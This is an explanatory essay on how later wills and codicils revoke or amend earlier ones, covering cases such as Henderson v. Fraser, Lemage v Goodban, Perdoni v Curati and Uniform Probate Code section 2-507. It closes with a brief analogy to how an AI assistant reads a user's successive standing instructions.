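# How later wills and codicils revoke or amend earlier ones, and what this suggests for an AI's accumulated instructions

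## Wills, codicils and two ways of reading a series of instructions

A will is a document in which a person, the testator, directs who should receive their estate, which is the property, money and possessions they leave when they die. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report by the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, identifies three characteristics of a will: it expresses the testator's intentions, it has no effect until death, and the testator can revoke it at any time before then.

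A will has no effect until its maker dies, so people feel free to revise it. Someone might sign one at forty, change it when a child is born or a friend falls out of favour, and change it again at eighty. The maker may leave three or four papers, signed years apart, and is no longer alive to explain them.

The executor, whom the testator usually names in the will, acts on those papers. The executor collects the estate, pays the debts and hands out what is left. To do this, they normally need a grant of probate, a court's confirmation that the will is valid and that the executor has authority to carry it out. An executor who cannot tell what the papers mean can ask the court.

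A codicil is a later document that amends or adds to an existing will. Section 1 of the *Wills Act 1837*, still the main statute in England and Wales, defines "will" to include a codicil, so a one-page codicil has the same legal standing as the long will it amends. Either document can be called an "instrument". A will is valid under English law only if it is in writing and the testator signs it in front of two witnesses, present at the same time, who also sign it. Lawyers call this executing the will. A codicil must be executed in the same way, and so, under section 21 of the Act, must almost any change the testator later makes on the will itself.

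*Barrett v Hammond & Ors* (2020), a High Court case, concerned the estate of Robert Black, a research chemist. His 1998 will provided for his wife or, if she died first, for a long list of others. After some fixed sums, it divided the residue (what is left after debts, expenses and specific gifts) into fifty-two parts, with six for each of six people and two for each of eight charities. In 2005 Black signed a codicil that removed two of the people and added two charities with two parts each. The shares then added up to forty-four parts, but the will still divided the residue into fifty-two.

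Eight parts, worth about £144,000, therefore had no beneficiary. At that stage of the case, in 2019, Master Kaye held that they fell into intestacy, the statutory scheme for property that no valid will disposes of. The rest of the will stood, so the intestacy was partial. It would have benefited Black's own next of kin, although, on the evidence, his attachments were to his wife's family. The executor then brought a separate claim for rectification, in which a court corrects the wording of a will instead of interpreting it.

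### Ways to revoke a will

Section 20 of the *Wills Act 1837* lets a testator revoke a will, a codicil or part of either by executing another will or codicil, or by a written declaration of an intention to revoke, executed like a will. The testator can also burn, tear or otherwise destroy the paper, or have someone else do so in their presence and at their direction, provided the testator intends to revoke it. *Revoking wills* (Loizou, 2021), a barrister's outline of the subject, adds marriage and civil partnership, which normally revoke an existing will in England. The Law Commission wants to abolish that rule.

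The Law Commission has also drafted a bill that would replace the 1837 Act and set out the methods of revocation in modern language, but it is not law. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that the government had not yet published its formal response, eighteen months after the recommendations came out.

In the United States, wills are governed by state law, and some states have adopted the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute. Section 2-507(a) of the Code appears in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Revocation by writing or by act* (1996). It says that a later will revokes an earlier one, or part of one, "expressly or by inconsistency". Burning, tearing, canceling, obliterating or destroying a will also revokes it if the testator intends it to. Hawaii counts a tear even if it touches none of the words. The Massachusetts General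 Court's *Section 2-507* has a very similar definition but omits this detail.

Express revocation uses words such as "I revoke all former wills". Revocation by inconsistency happens without such words, when a later provision cancels an earlier one because the two cannot both take effect. Section 20 does not mention revocation by inconsistency, but English courts have long recognised it. Loizou points out that the reach of an express revocation clause may depend on how a court interprets it, and cites *Re Wayland* (1951), where the will declared that it dealt only with the testator's estate in a particular place.

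A torn will raises questions of fact, such as who tore it and why, whereas a later will or codicil requires somebody to interpret two texts and decide how much of the older one is still in force.

### The integrated reading and the override stack

There are two clear-cut ways to make that decision. The names used for them here are not terms of probate law, and judges do not classify themselves by them.

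On the integrated reading, all the wills and codicils in force form one text. A later provision displaces an earlier one only where the two cannot both take effect, and everything else remains in effect.

In the override stack reading, each will or codicil is a dated layer. The latest layer that covers a question governs it, whether or not the older provision is compatible with the newer one. If the testator removes that layer, the layer below it governs again.

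A testator leaves £100,000 after debts and costs. The will gives £10,000 to Anna and the residue to Ben. A codicil reads: "In place of the £10,000 I gave Anna, I give her £5,000." Under both readings, Anna receives £5,000 and Ben £95,000. Under one, this is because the testator made clear that Anna cannot have both gifts, and under the other, because the codicil is the latest layer to deal with her.

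If the codicil omits the opening words and reads only "I give Anna £5,000", the integrated reading adds this to her earlier gift, since a person can receive two gifts. Anna then gets £15,000 and Ben gets £85,000. Under the override stack, Anna still gets £5,000.

The judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed about a codicil of this kind in *Henderson v. Fraser* (1923). Joseph Henderson's will of 1919 gave $20,000 to his niece Muriel and $10,000 to his niece Evelyn. In January 1920, while staying in California and apparently without the will at hand, he signed a codicil. It confirmed the will "save in so far as any part is inconsistent with this codicil" and gave each niece $25,000. The nieces would receive $25,000 each if the new gifts replaced the old, or $45,000 for Muriel and $35,000 for Evelyn if the new gifts were additional. The trial judge held that they replaced the old gifts,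 but the Court of Appeal of British Columbia held that they were additional. The Supreme Court split three to three, so the Court of Appeal's decision stood.

Justice Duff started from the general rule that a legacy in a codicil is presumed to be additional to one that the will gives the same person. He applied the test of the integrated reading, which is whether the gifts are incompatible. He saw nothing incompatible in two gifts to one niece, so he concluded that the earlier gifts were not "inconsistent" with the codicil and survived. Chief Justice Davies took "inconsistent" to mean "at variance with", and on that meaning a legacy of $20,000 is at variance with one of $25,000. He also gave weight to the fact that, if the gifts were additional, the estate could not pay all its cash legacies in full and each would shrink by 15 per cent. Justice Anglin answered that Henderson may well not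 have known of the shortfall, since he owned land and speculative shares of uncertain value. He added that a man who meant to replace a gift would almost certainly have written "instead of".

Davies's account is the more natural guess about what an uncle wanted when he gave two nieces equal sums, but Duff's is hard to fault as an account of the words Henderson signed. Davies believed he had found Henderson's intention in the codicil. His result matches what the override stack would give, but he did not adopt the stack as a method. Duff and Anglin treated the rule of addition as a presumption that clear enough words could displace. Both readings are likewise best understood as defaults for cases that the testator's words do not settle.

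### Four points of difference

The two readings differ most visibly on whether gifts add up. They can also differ on how much of the earlier text a conflict displaces, whether one clause affects the meaning of another, what date the text is treated as having, and what happens when a later document is revoked.

Suppose the will gives Anna £10,000 when she turns twenty-five, and a codicil gives her £20,000 "in place of the £10,000". Must she still wait? On the integrated reading, only the sums conflict, so the age condition stays. On the override stack, the answer depends on how we frame the question. If we ask only how much Anna receives, the codicil settles the amount and the will still supplies the age condition. If we ask what she receives and on what terms, the codicil covers both and she need not wait. The stack has no rule for choosing between these framings. The Uniform Probate Code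 supplies presumptions for the largest version of the problem, which is whether a later will replaces an earlier one entirely or only supplements it.

One clause can also affect the meaning of another. Suppose a codicil gives £1,000 to "each of my children, including my stepson Daniel", and the earlier will leaves the residue to "my children". Someone who reads the two documents as a single text has reason to give "my children" the same meaning throughout, so Daniel also shares the residue. If they are read as an override stack, the codicil does not cover the residue, so the will governs it in its original sense and Daniel gets only his £1,000. The fifty-two parts before the High Court raised a similar problem. An integrated reader could have argued that, after the new list of gifts, "fifty-two" simply meant the number of parts given away, which was by then forty-four. Master Kaye's construction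 left the number as it was, so reading the documents together does not guarantee that one clause will correct another.

Dates matter because the same words can refer to different people at different times. A will of 2010 leaves £5,000 to "my present gardener", who is Tom. By 2020, when the testator signs a codicil to change the executor, the gardener is Ruth. Reading the documents as layers, each with its own date, favours Tom, while reading them as a single text favours Ruth, because a single text more naturally takes the date of the last signature. Under the probate doctrine of republication, a codicil makes the will it amends count as made on the codicil's date. In the Supreme Court of Canada, Duff mentioned this doctrine as a reason why Henderson's confirming clause might be superfluous.

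The two readings also differ if the testator who cut Anna's gift from £10,000 to £5,000 later revokes the codicil. On the override stack, the £10,000 gift returns automatically because the will still contains it. On the integrated reading, the codicil had already deleted the £10,000 from the text, so revoking the codicil removes the £5,000 too and leaves Anna with nothing until the testator writes a gift back in. The Law Commission's draft bill keeps the existing English rule that a revoked will revives only if the testator executes it again or makes a valid codicil reviving it.

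### Why the question arises for an AI assistant

An assistant that manages somebody's payments, diary or correspondence for months has to read a series of instructions that its user seldom drafted as a whole. Here, the principal is the person whose instructions an AI system acts on. The context is the text available to the model when it produces a reply, such as the conversation so far and any saved notes. A standing instruction is one that the principal intends to apply until they withdraw it, such as "keep your replies short".

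Suppose that in January a principal tells an assistant to send a food bank £50 a month. In April they write, "Send the food bank £20 a month." In June they write, "Ignore what I told you in April." The April message could mean £70 a month or £20. After June the figure could be £50 or nothing. The same questions arose about Anna's legacy. The principal may also be in much the same position as Henderson, who could not remember the date of the will he was amending.

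The comparison is only an analogy, and none of the statutes or judgments above draws it. Most people would probably take the April message to mean £20, the reverse of the presumption Duff applied to legacies, so the legal defaults may not carry over even where the structure does. The Law Commission notes that a will lacking the required formalities is currently invalid in England, however clear the person's wishes were, and this keeps most passing remarks out of the series. A chat has no such filter, so an aside can sit in the context beside a considered instruction. An executor also acts once, after the series is complete, while an assistant has to act in May without knowing what instructions will come in June, though it can ask its principal, who is still alive.

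## Lemage v Goodban: several papers read as one will

English judges adopted a version of the integrated reading in the nineteenth century. In the leading case, *Lemage v Goodban* (1865), the Court of Probate had to decide how a later will affected gifts made in an earlier one. One side argued that when someone leaves several papers, each in the form of a last will, a court should treat them as one will only if it is satisfied that the person meant them to operate together. Sir J. P. Wilde agreed that intention is the only guide but thought that this argument looked for the wrong intention. For him the question was "What dispositions did he intend?", a disposition being a direction about who gets what. It did not matter how many papers the testator expected a court to accept. The High Court reproduced the central passage and applied Wilde's reasoning in *Perdoni & Anor v Curati* (2011).

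Lawyers still quote Wilde's definition of a man's will as "the aggregate of his testamentary intentions", so long as they are in writing and executed as the statute requires. Wilde saw no reason why a will should not consist of several separate papers, since a single document can run to several sheets. If two of the papers overlapped, he thought that was no worse than one document repeating itself. The aggregate excludes gifts that the testator has revoked and notes that nobody witnessed.

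### When a later paper displaces an earlier one

Wilde took his test from a textbook on executors by Mr Justice Williams. Under that test, a later will revokes an earlier one only if it does so "expressly, or in effect", or if the two cannot stand together. If they conflict only in part, the later will revokes only the conflicting parts of the earlier one. The High Court summarised this in 2011 as a presumption against implied revocation, which only a logical inconsistency between the documents can overcome. The Court of Appeal kept the presumption a year later, according to Law Journals' *Curati v Perdoni & anr*.

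In practice this means going through the earlier will gift by gift. Each gift stays unless the testator expressly revoked it or an executor could not carry it out alongside everything in the later paper. Removing one gift does not remove the others.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, gives an easy case in its manual for inheritance tax staff (*IHTM12072*). Gary writes "All my goods to Adam" in a 1989 will and "All my goods to Barbara" in a 2001 will. No executor can carry out both gifts, so the later will impliedly revokes the gift to Adam. If Gary had instead left Adam £5,000 in the 1989 will and Barbara £5,000 in the 2001 will, the executor could pay both, and the gift to Adam would stand.

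The names testators give their papers matter much less than one might expect. In *In re Hawksley's Settlement; Black v Tidy* (1934), a woman described her second will as her last will and referred in it to the first as cancelled. She had also written "cancelled" on a copy of the first. Mr Justice Luxmoore held that none of these was enough to revoke the first will completely. The first will was revoked because the second was wholly inconsistent with it. The ruling fits Wilde's approach, since the judge was comparing gifts, and the word "cancelled" described what she thought had happened to a paper.

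Mary Reeves left a messier pair of wills, dated April 1903 and August 1905. In the first, she left her pearl necklace to her niece Patty and her emerald ring to her niece Elsie. In the second, she swapped the two gifts. In *Reeves v Reeves* (1909), the King's Bench Division (Ireland) followed *Lemage* and admitted both wills to probate. Only one niece can own the necklace, so on Wilde's test the later will governs the jewellery.

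The harder clause concerned property that had belonged to her sister Rebecca, which Mary had power to divide among the family. In 1903 she listed some small legacies out of it and gave the rest to her nephew Tom. In 1905 she listed legacies again and described what remained, including the numbers of two houses in Great George's Street. But the sentence then runs on into a gift of different land to her brother's widow, and it is hard to tell whether Mary had named anyone to take the rest of Rebecca's property. The judges held that a court may look at the punctuation and capital letters in the original will to see where a sentence ends. They also held that Mary had not intended to revoke the gift to Tom or her choice of executors, so the 1903 will supplied the name that was missing in 1905.

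In an override stack, where a later will replaces an earlier one on any subject it deals with, whether Tom gets Rebecca's property would depend on whether an unfinished sentence counts as dealing with it. If it does, the earlier will no longer applies to the property, and nobody takes it under either will. The *Lemage* test avoids that problem because a sentence that gives the property to nobody does not conflict with a gift of it to Tom.

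The test can sometimes work even when nobody knows which paper came last. In *Townsend v Moore*, decided in December 1904, the court had to decide how far one codicil had revoked another. It said that when the order of signing is uncertain and the provisions seem inconsistent, judges will try to read them so that both can stand. An override stack can't resolve such a case, because it has no top layer unless the order is known. But the integrated reading also needs the order if the papers truly conflict. When two papers with the same date can't be reconciled and nobody can establish which was signed first, the court admits neither to probate.

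### What a codicil leaves alone

A codicil presupposes that the will stays in force, so there is even less reason to think that the testator meant to revoke all of it. The older authority on this is *Hearle v. Hicks* (1832), a reported House of Lords decision.

John Hicks lived at Plomer Hill House in Buckinghamshire, which he held by copyhold, an old form of tenure under the lord of a manor. His will of 1821 gave his wife, Susanna, £300 a year and the use of the house for life, unless she remarried, moved out or rented it to somebody else. In September 1822 he signed a fourth codicil, which revoked "several of the dispositions" he had made of his freehold, copyhold and personal estate and gave "all and every" such estate to his daughter, Anna Maria Hearle. The codicil also confirmed the annuities and "donations" he had already made, gave Susanna another £100 a year and confirmed everything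 else in the will and earlier codicils. Hicks died in 1825, and Anna Maria and her husband sued Susanna for the house.

The codicil's literal wording gave them a good case, since all of Hicks's copyhold estate must include Plomer Hill. But "several" dispositions need not mean all of them, Hicks did not identify the ones he was revoking, and he was increasing his wife's income in the same document. The judges held that the revocation did not apply to the house clearly and certainly enough to undo an explicit gift, so Susanna kept her home. The published report lists six later cases, from 1873 to 1899, in which courts approved and acted on the decision.

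Lawyers draw two rules from this line of cases, and the Illinois Appellate Court's *McDavid v. Miller* (1910) contains both. A court disturbs the will only so far as is "absolutely necessary" to give effect to the codicil, and a codicil does not cut down a clear gift unless it shows a clear intention to do so. The second rule helps to decide whether there is a conflict at all when the later words could be read either way, and the first limits how much of the will is displaced if there is one. The second rule also applies within a single will. In 1905 the High Court of Australia refused to let doubtful words later in a will, which seemed to imply an earlier gift to great-grandchildren, reduce a clear gift to the generation before.

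Suppose a testator leaves £100,000 after debts and costs. The will gives £10,000 to Anna, £20,000 to Clara and the residue to Ben, who would receive £70,000. A codicil reads, "I revoke the £20,000 I gave Clara and give her £5,000 instead. I am sure Ben will see the children right." Anna still gets £10,000, Clara gets £5,000 and Ben now gets £85,000, because the unchanged residue clause covers £15,000 more than before. Although the remark about the children may hint that Ben should share his money, a court would be unlikely to let it reduce his gift, because the remark names no children and no sum, while the will makes the gift in plain terms.

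Leaving the residue clause alone works less well if it contains a figure that depended on the old gifts, like Robert Black's fifty-two parts in *Barrett v Hammond*. Fieldings Porter, a law firm, reports that the court eventually rectified the will, attributing the mismatch to a clerical error and replacing "fifty-two" with "forty-four". The court reasoned that a man who had disposed of his whole estate in a detailed will was unlikely to have wanted a codicil to create a partial intestacy. The reasoning is persuasive, but it concerns what Black was trying to do, and the court could act on it only because it had a separate power to change his words.

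### Two legacies to the same person

Each of Mary Reeves's wills also gives £100 to her niece Rebecca Hill. If both wills stand, should Rebecca receive £100 or £200?

This kind of confusion is common. In the New Jersey Court of Chancery's *Dickinson v. Overton* (1896), eight people had each received more than one legacy from the same series of papers, and it took a lawsuit to determine whether all of them were payable. Courts usually presume that the gifts add up, as Justice Duff did for Joseph Henderson's nieces. Lawyers associate this presumption with *Hooley v Hatton*, an eighteenth-century English case that counsel cited in that dispute. But it covers only legacies in separate instruments. When both are in the same instrument, according to *In re the Estate of Neill*, courts presume that the later one replaces the earlier one. The Illinois Appellate Court added that the presumption for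 separate instruments applies whether or not the sums are equal.

In the same £100,000 estate, a will gives £10,000 to Anna and the residue to Ben, and a codicil reads only, "I give Anna £15,000." If the gifts are additional, Anna receives £25,000 and Ben £75,000. If the codicil's gift is a substitute, she receives £15,000 and he receives £85,000. The difference is the earlier £10,000 gift, which comes entirely out of Ben's residue. In *Neill*, a second codicil gave $12,300 to people who already had $9,000 between them under the earlier papers, so they stood to receive $21,300 if the gifts were additional.

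Lord Cranworth, whom Justice Mignault quoted in the Supreme Court of Canada, explained why gifts in two separate papers are normally added together: someone who has twice said he gives "must be understood to mean to give twice". But a testator who repeats a gift within a single will has also said it twice, so the difference must be that separate papers are signed on separate occasions. If a will gives Anna £10,000 on page two and again on page nine, the most likely explanation is that someone forgot page two. The testator signed both pages at the same time, and a person who wanted her to have £20,000 would normally have written £20,000. Someone who signs a codicil three years later is making a gift on a second occasion, and may have grown richer or fonder of Anna since the first.

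The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the papers as a single text. If the words "I give Anna £10,000" were moved from the codicil to page nine of the will, Anna's presumed total would fall from £20,000 to £10,000, even though the wording was the same. If separate papers really were like the sheets of one document, as in Wilde's comparison, the gift's location would not matter. An executor can pay two legacies wherever they appear, so a purely integrated reading would give Anna £20,000 in both cases.

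Courts read the papers together but keep track of where one ends and the next begins, and they treat that boundary as evidence of what the testator meant. This differs from an override stack because the later paper adds to the earlier gift instead of replacing it.

In *Rice v. Boston Port & Seaman's Aid Society* (1875), a will and a codicil each gave $5,000 to the same charity. A judge of the New Hampshire Supreme Court wrote that he looked at the two papers together, but "not, indeed, as one instrument". The court had already decided, with some hesitation, that the testator had repeated the gift by oversight. The judge re-examined the authorities and reached the same conclusion, again with doubt, so the charity received $5,000 instead of $10,000.

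Other courts have found ways around the presumption. In the New York Surrogate's Court's *In re the Estate of Karstens* (1938), the judge accepted that gifts in different instruments carry a presumption in favour of the legatee, but concluded from the three papers before him that a later gift of $1,000 merely restated one in the will. In *Russell v Dickson* (1853), which the Canadian judges discussed at length, the testator began a codicil, signed a few days before he died, with the words "Not having time to alter my will". The House of Lords took this, among other circumstances, as a sign that the new legacy was to replace the old one. Lord Cranworth admitted in that case that courts had sometimes acted on very small circumstances. Lord Justice James complained in a later case, *Wilson v O'Leary*, that judges should not let a "mere balance of probabilities" fritter the rule away. It is hard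 to follow both, and a lawyer advising Anna could not be very confident which approach her judge would take.

### Consistency the testator never considered

A critic could object that courts find consistency between documents their maker never compared. Henderson apparently wrote his codicil without the will in front of him. Justice Mignault observed in the Supreme Court of Canada that two gifts of money can always be added together. If "inconsistent" means only that an executor cannot carry out both, no legacy of money could ever be inconsistent with another to the same person. He thought Henderson was referring to an inconsistency that Henderson himself believed existed. Adding the gifts together also preserves the $10,000 gap between the nieces, which the equal gifts in the codicil seem meant to remove.

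Italian judges have taken the complaint further. The High Court describes a 2009 decision of the Court of Cassation about a man who made two wills in 1986. In January he named his wife as his universal heir, with his niece to inherit if his wife died before him or at the same time. In April he again named his wife as universal heir but didn't mention the niece. His wife died first. Italian law has a principle of preserving earlier wills where possible, and the April will didn't expressly exclude the niece, but the courts held that it had revoked her gift. His wife was already his heir, so they could see no purpose in the second will except to remove the niece and the legacies that depended on her. One of their reasons therefore concerned why someone would write a second will at all, which a test of logical inconsistency leaves out. The English court reached the opposite result on a similar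 pair of wills in *Perdoni*.

Defenders of the English approach begin with the fact that the testator is dead. In *Perdoni* Mr Justice Sales stressed that courts interpret a will objectively, so that everyone can know where they stand, and that the testator's private belief about what had happened to an earlier will does not control its meaning. Lord Justice James made the same point in *Wilson v O'Leary*, admitting that the case had taken too long because he had been trying to find out what the testator meant, when his job was to find out what the papers meant. Justice Duff quoted him with approval in Henderson's case. The Italian inference shows the danger of guessing at intentions, because the man may have wanted to drop his niece, but he may also have written a short will in a hurry and assumed that the January arrangements would cover the rest.

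The rule also guards against the more drastic error, which is to find a conflict where there is none and so destroy a gift that the testator executed. A court that wrongly finds consistency at least carries out words that the testator signed. This is a strong argument in the case of Susanna Hicks, who could have lost her home to a vague clause about "several" dispositions. It is weaker when one person is left two legacies, because the second reduces what someone else receives. Henderson's will left the residue to his nephew in a clause just as clear as the gifts to the nieces, but once the Court of Appeal's ruling stood and both nieces took both legacies, there was no residue left for him.

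## The Uniform Probate Code's test for replacing or supplementing an earlier will

An English judge who follows *Lemage* compares gifts one at a time, so parts of an earlier will can survive a later one that covers everything the testator owned. Under the Uniform Probate Code, the American model statute, a court starts with the broader question of whether the testator meant the later will to replace the earlier one or add to it.

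Section 2-507(b) applies when a later will does not expressly revoke the earlier one. If the testator intended the later will "to replace rather than supplement" the earlier one, the whole earlier will is revoked, including gifts that an executor could have carried out alongside the new ones. The drafters still called this revocation by inconsistency, but the term is broader here than in the English cases, because two wills with compatible gifts count as inconsistent if the testator wanted only the later one to take effect.

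Testators who leave out a revocation clause seldom say whether they want the later will to replace the earlier one or supplement it, so subsections (c) and (d) contain two presumptions. If the later will makes "a complete disposition of the testator's estate", a court presumes that the testator meant to replace the earlier will. If it does not, the court presumes that the testator meant to supplement the earlier will, which then loses only the parts that conflict with the later one. Anyone who disputes the presumption needs clear and convincing evidence, an American standard of proof that is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard.

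A court applying the section therefore first checks that the later will is valid, since an invalid will revokes nothing. It then looks for an express revocation clause. If there isn't one, it asks whether the later will disposes of the whole estate, adopts the matching presumption and hears any evidence against it. It compares the two wills gift by gift only if it concludes that the later one is a supplement.

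### What the 1990 revision added

The original Code allowed revocation by inconsistency but gave judges no standard for deciding whether a later will revoked all or only part of an earlier one. According to the official comment, reprinted in *Section 2-507. Revocation by Writing or by Act* (2015), some courts "seem to have been puzzled" about which standard to apply. The 1990 revision supplied one in subsections (b) to (d).

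The drafters took their standard from the Restatement (Second) of Property (Donative Transfers), section 34.2, comment b. Restatements are published by the American Law Institute and summarize case law as rules. They do not bind judges, but judges often follow them. The drafters reasoned that a later will that disposes of only part of an estate is "more in the nature of a codicil". They added that courts had applied the same standard without a statute, and cited *Gilbert v. Gilbert*, a 1983 Kentucky decision.

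The test makes sense given how people write wills. A woman who wants to change one gift has little reason to restate the rest of her plan. If she restates the unchanged parts too, she has probably tried to produce a consolidated text, a single current statement of everything in force, which would make the older will unnecessary.

The presumption also determines how much the latest layer covers, which the override stack leaves open. Under the Code, a will that disposes of the whole estate is presumed to cover every question about who gets what, even if it does not mention a particular person or gift.

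### One estate and two versions of a later will

The example below comes from the official comment, with names in place of single letters and an added gift to Dora.

Five years before her death, Grace signs a will leaving her antique desk to Arthur, $20,000 to Beth, $15,000 to Dora and the residue to Carl. Arthur dies two years later. Grace then signs a second will, leaving the desk to Arthur's widow, Xenia, $10,000 to Beth and the residue to Carl. The second will does not mention Dora or the first will. Grace dies owning the desk, worth $10,000, and other property worth $90,000.

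The second will disposes of everything, so the court presumes that it replaced the first. Unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, Xenia gets the desk, Beth gets $10,000, Carl gets the remaining $80,000, and Dora gets nothing.

Now suppose the second will ends after the gift to Beth, with no residue clause. It no longer disposes of the whole estate, so the court presumes Grace meant it to supplement the first will. The two gifts of the desk conflict, so Xenia takes the desk under the second will. The second will doesn't conflict with the first will's gifts to Dora and Carl, so Dora gets her $15,000 and Carl takes the residue.

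Beth's share is harder to determine. The drafters deliberately set no presumption about whether her $10,000 replaces the earlier $20,000 or adds to it, and left courts to interpret the wills in each case. In states whose courts follow the old presumption from *Hooley v Hatton*, that gifts in separate instruments are added together, Beth would have a good claim to $30,000.

| | Second will with a residue clause | No residue clause; Beth's new gift replaces the old | No residue clause; Beth's two gifts add up |
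|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | Desk ($10,000) | Desk ($10,000) | Desk ($10,000) |
| Beth | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Dora | Nothing | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Carl | $80,000 | $65,000 | $45,000 |

Carl is the residuary beneficiary under both wills, so the clause naming him in the second will looks like mere repetition, but Dora loses her whole gift because of it. The Code's defenders can reply that the repetition is the best evidence of what Grace intended, since she would not have needed to name Carl again if she had thought of the second document as an amendment. That is persuasive, but it is an inference from how Grace wrote, and Dora may have lost $15,000 because Grace copied the layout of her old will.

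Dora would have a better chance under a strict English approach, because an executor can pay her $15,000 before handing the residue to Carl, so the two provisions are logically consistent. She could still lose, because English judges have sometimes found a second will wholly inconsistent with the first, as Mr Justice Luxmoore did in *Hawksley*.

In some cases it is also unclear whether a will makes a "complete disposition." The second will in the drafters' example is incomplete because it lacks a residue clause, but subsection (c) does not mention residue clauses. Suppose Grace's second will left the desk to Xenia and "all my money and investments" to Beth, and Grace owned nothing else. That will disposes of her whole estate without a residue clause, so under the statute's wording the court should presume that it replaces the first. If she had also owned an old car, the second will would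 not have covered everything, and a court could presume that it was a supplement and give the car to Carl under the first will. A judge might well look for a way to avoid that result, since such a small asset is an odd basis for deciding whether Grace meant to replace her first will.

### How much evidence displaces the presumption

Suppose the second will does have a residue clause, and Dora finds a letter Grace sent to a friend the day after signing that will: "I've made a small addition to my will, so that Xenia gets the desk." If the letter is clear and convincing evidence that Grace meant to supplement the first will, the presumption fails and Dora receives her $15,000. If the judge thinks only that Dora is probably right, the presumption stands and she receives nothing.

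Several states have kept this demanding standard. The Hawaii State Legislature enacted it in 1996, and it appears in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 15-11-507*, the Colorado version, and in the Montana Legislature's *72-2-527. Revocation by writing or act*. It also appears in more recent legislation, including the Maine Legislature's *Revocation by Writing or by Act*, enacted in 2017, and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Sec. 524.2-507* (2023), which incorporates an amendment from that year.

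In the Massachusetts General Court's version, each presumption takes effect if it "is not rebutted", with no indication of how strong the rebuttal must be. A judge there has to find the standard of proof in the state's general law of evidence. If that is the ordinary civil standard, Dora's letter could win her $15,000 in Massachusetts and nothing in Colorado, even if both judges read it the same way and found it equally believable.

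A lower standard would sometimes hurt the people named in the earlier will. Suppose Grace's second will has no residue clause, and her next of kin claim that she meant it to replace the first. If they succeed, the first will is revoked. Xenia gets the desk, Beth gets $10,000 and the remaining $80,000 passes under the intestacy rules, which may well give it to the next of kin. Carl and Dora would therefore want the court to insist on clear and convincing evidence.

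The strict standard is easier to defend in that case than in Dora's. When a court presumes that a later will supplements an earlier one, a high standard protects signed gifts against the recollections of relatives who stand to gain. When it presumes replacement, the same standard makes signed gifts harder to save, even though the testator never wrote that they were cancelled. The drafters applied the standard to both presumptions and did not explain why in the comment.

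Wisconsin's legislators kept the strict standard but changed when the rule applies. Under section 853.11 of the state's statutes, published by FindLaw, a testator's intention to replace an earlier will revokes it "regardless of whether" the later will expressly revokes it. The model Code's test begins "If a subsequent will does not expressly revoke a previous will". A lawyer could therefore argue that the Code's test doesn't cover a later will that expressly revokes one gift, such as "I revoke the $20,000 I gave Beth", and then sets out a whole new plan. The Wisconsin wording seems to rule out that argument, because the court considers whether the testator intended to replace the earlier will either way.

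Whether a later will replaces or supplements an earlier one also affects which papers a court admits to probate. Counsel Stack's *Arizona § 14-3410* (2026) contains a companion rule for cases where two or more instruments are offered. The court may admit more than one if neither revokes the other expressly or totally by implication, but its order must indicate which provisions control the nomination of an executor. If Grace's second will is a supplement, the court can admit both wills, and it must settle at least that question before anyone distributes the estate.

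### "The rest of my property"

A California appeal court had to make the same choice in 1962 without the Code's presumptions. In *Lee v. Armstrong*, a Mrs Wiemer had left a formal will and a later holographic will, written in her own hand. The handwritten will contained the words "Tommy — Lindy the rest of my property", referring to her foster great-grandchildren, Tommy and Linda. The formal will had its own residuary provisions.

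The trial court combined the two wills and held that "the rest" meant what was left after the executor had paid the specific gifts in both. The two residuary provisions therefore conflicted, so the later one prevailed, but the other gifts in the formal will survived. Tommy and Linda appealed, arguing that the handwritten will disposed of the whole estate, was wholly inconsistent with the formal one and should operate alone. The appeal court agreed.

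The trial judge carefully read the two documents together, and the wording allows that reading. Mrs Wiemer did not specify whether "the rest" meant what remained after the gifts on that sheet or after all the gifts she had ever made. The appeal court was right if she was thinking only of the sheet, but the trial court was right if she remembered her formal will and assumed that its gifts would still be paid.

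Under the Code, Tommy and Linda would start with the advantage. The handwritten will gives away everything not covered by its other gifts, so it makes a complete disposition of Mrs Wiemer's estate, and a court would presume that it replaced the formal will. The presumption would not establish what she meant by "the rest", but the people with gifts under the formal will would need clear and convincing evidence that she meant those gifts to stand.

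### Would Mr Curati's niece and nephew have inherited under the Code?

*Perdoni v Curati* is a harder test, because the later will covered everything the testator owned but made no provision for what actually happened.

Pierluigi Curati was born in Piacenza, Italy, in 1927 and moved to London in 1955, where he cooked in a restaurant owned by the parents of his future wife, Emilia. The couple later ran the restaurant and built up property in both countries. They had no children. In December 1980 each of them signed a formal English will that mirrored the other's. His covered only his property in England, which it left to Emilia if she survived him by a month and otherwise to her niece and nephew, Sylvana and Roberto Perdoni, in equal shares.

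In September 1994 the couple signed another matching pair of wills, which were short, handwritten and in Italian. Curati's named Emilia as his "erede universale", or sole heir. It did not expressly revoke the 1980 will or name anyone to inherit if she died first. She died in July 2007 and he died a year later, leaving an English estate worth about £2.1 million. If the 1980 will was still in force, the Perdonis would inherit it. If the 1994 will had revoked the earlier one, Curati had died intestate and his sister, Carmen, would inherit everything.

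The parties agreed that the answer depended on where Curati was domiciled in 1994, which broadly means the country he had made his permanent home. Mr Justice Sales decided that this was England and applied English law. If Emilia had survived, she would have taken everything under the 1994 will, and the gift to her in the 1980 will would have been redundant. But the 1994 will made no provision for her dying first, and the 1980 will did. The judge found no inconsistency between a gift to a wife and an earlier provision for her death, so the Perdonis inherited.

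Carmen argued in the Court of Appeal that her brother had forgotten the first will, as Maitland Chambers' *Carmen Curati v Sylvana & Roberto Perdoni* (2012) records. She added that he made the second when his wife Emilia had just learned she had a life-threatening illness, so he must have contemplated an intestacy. The court called this impermissible speculation and dismissed the appeal. The illness does not clearly help either side. He might well have thought about Emilia dying first, but he might also have remembered that he had dealt with that possibility in 1980.

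A court applying the Code would first look at how much of Curati's property the 1994 will covered. Sales found that "erede universale" meant that Emilia should inherit all of it, wherever it was. That looks like a complete disposition, so the court would presume that he meant to replace the 1980 will. With Emilia dead and no one named in her place, Carmen would take the estate.

The Perdonis could answer that the 1994 will was not complete. By the time Curati died, his only named heir was dead, so the will gave nothing to anyone. If a court tested completeness as of when Curati died, it would treat the 1994 will as a supplement, and the earlier will's provision for Emilia's death would survive, as it did in England. The drafters' example does not settle the point, because in it Xenia, Beth and Carl all outlive Grace.

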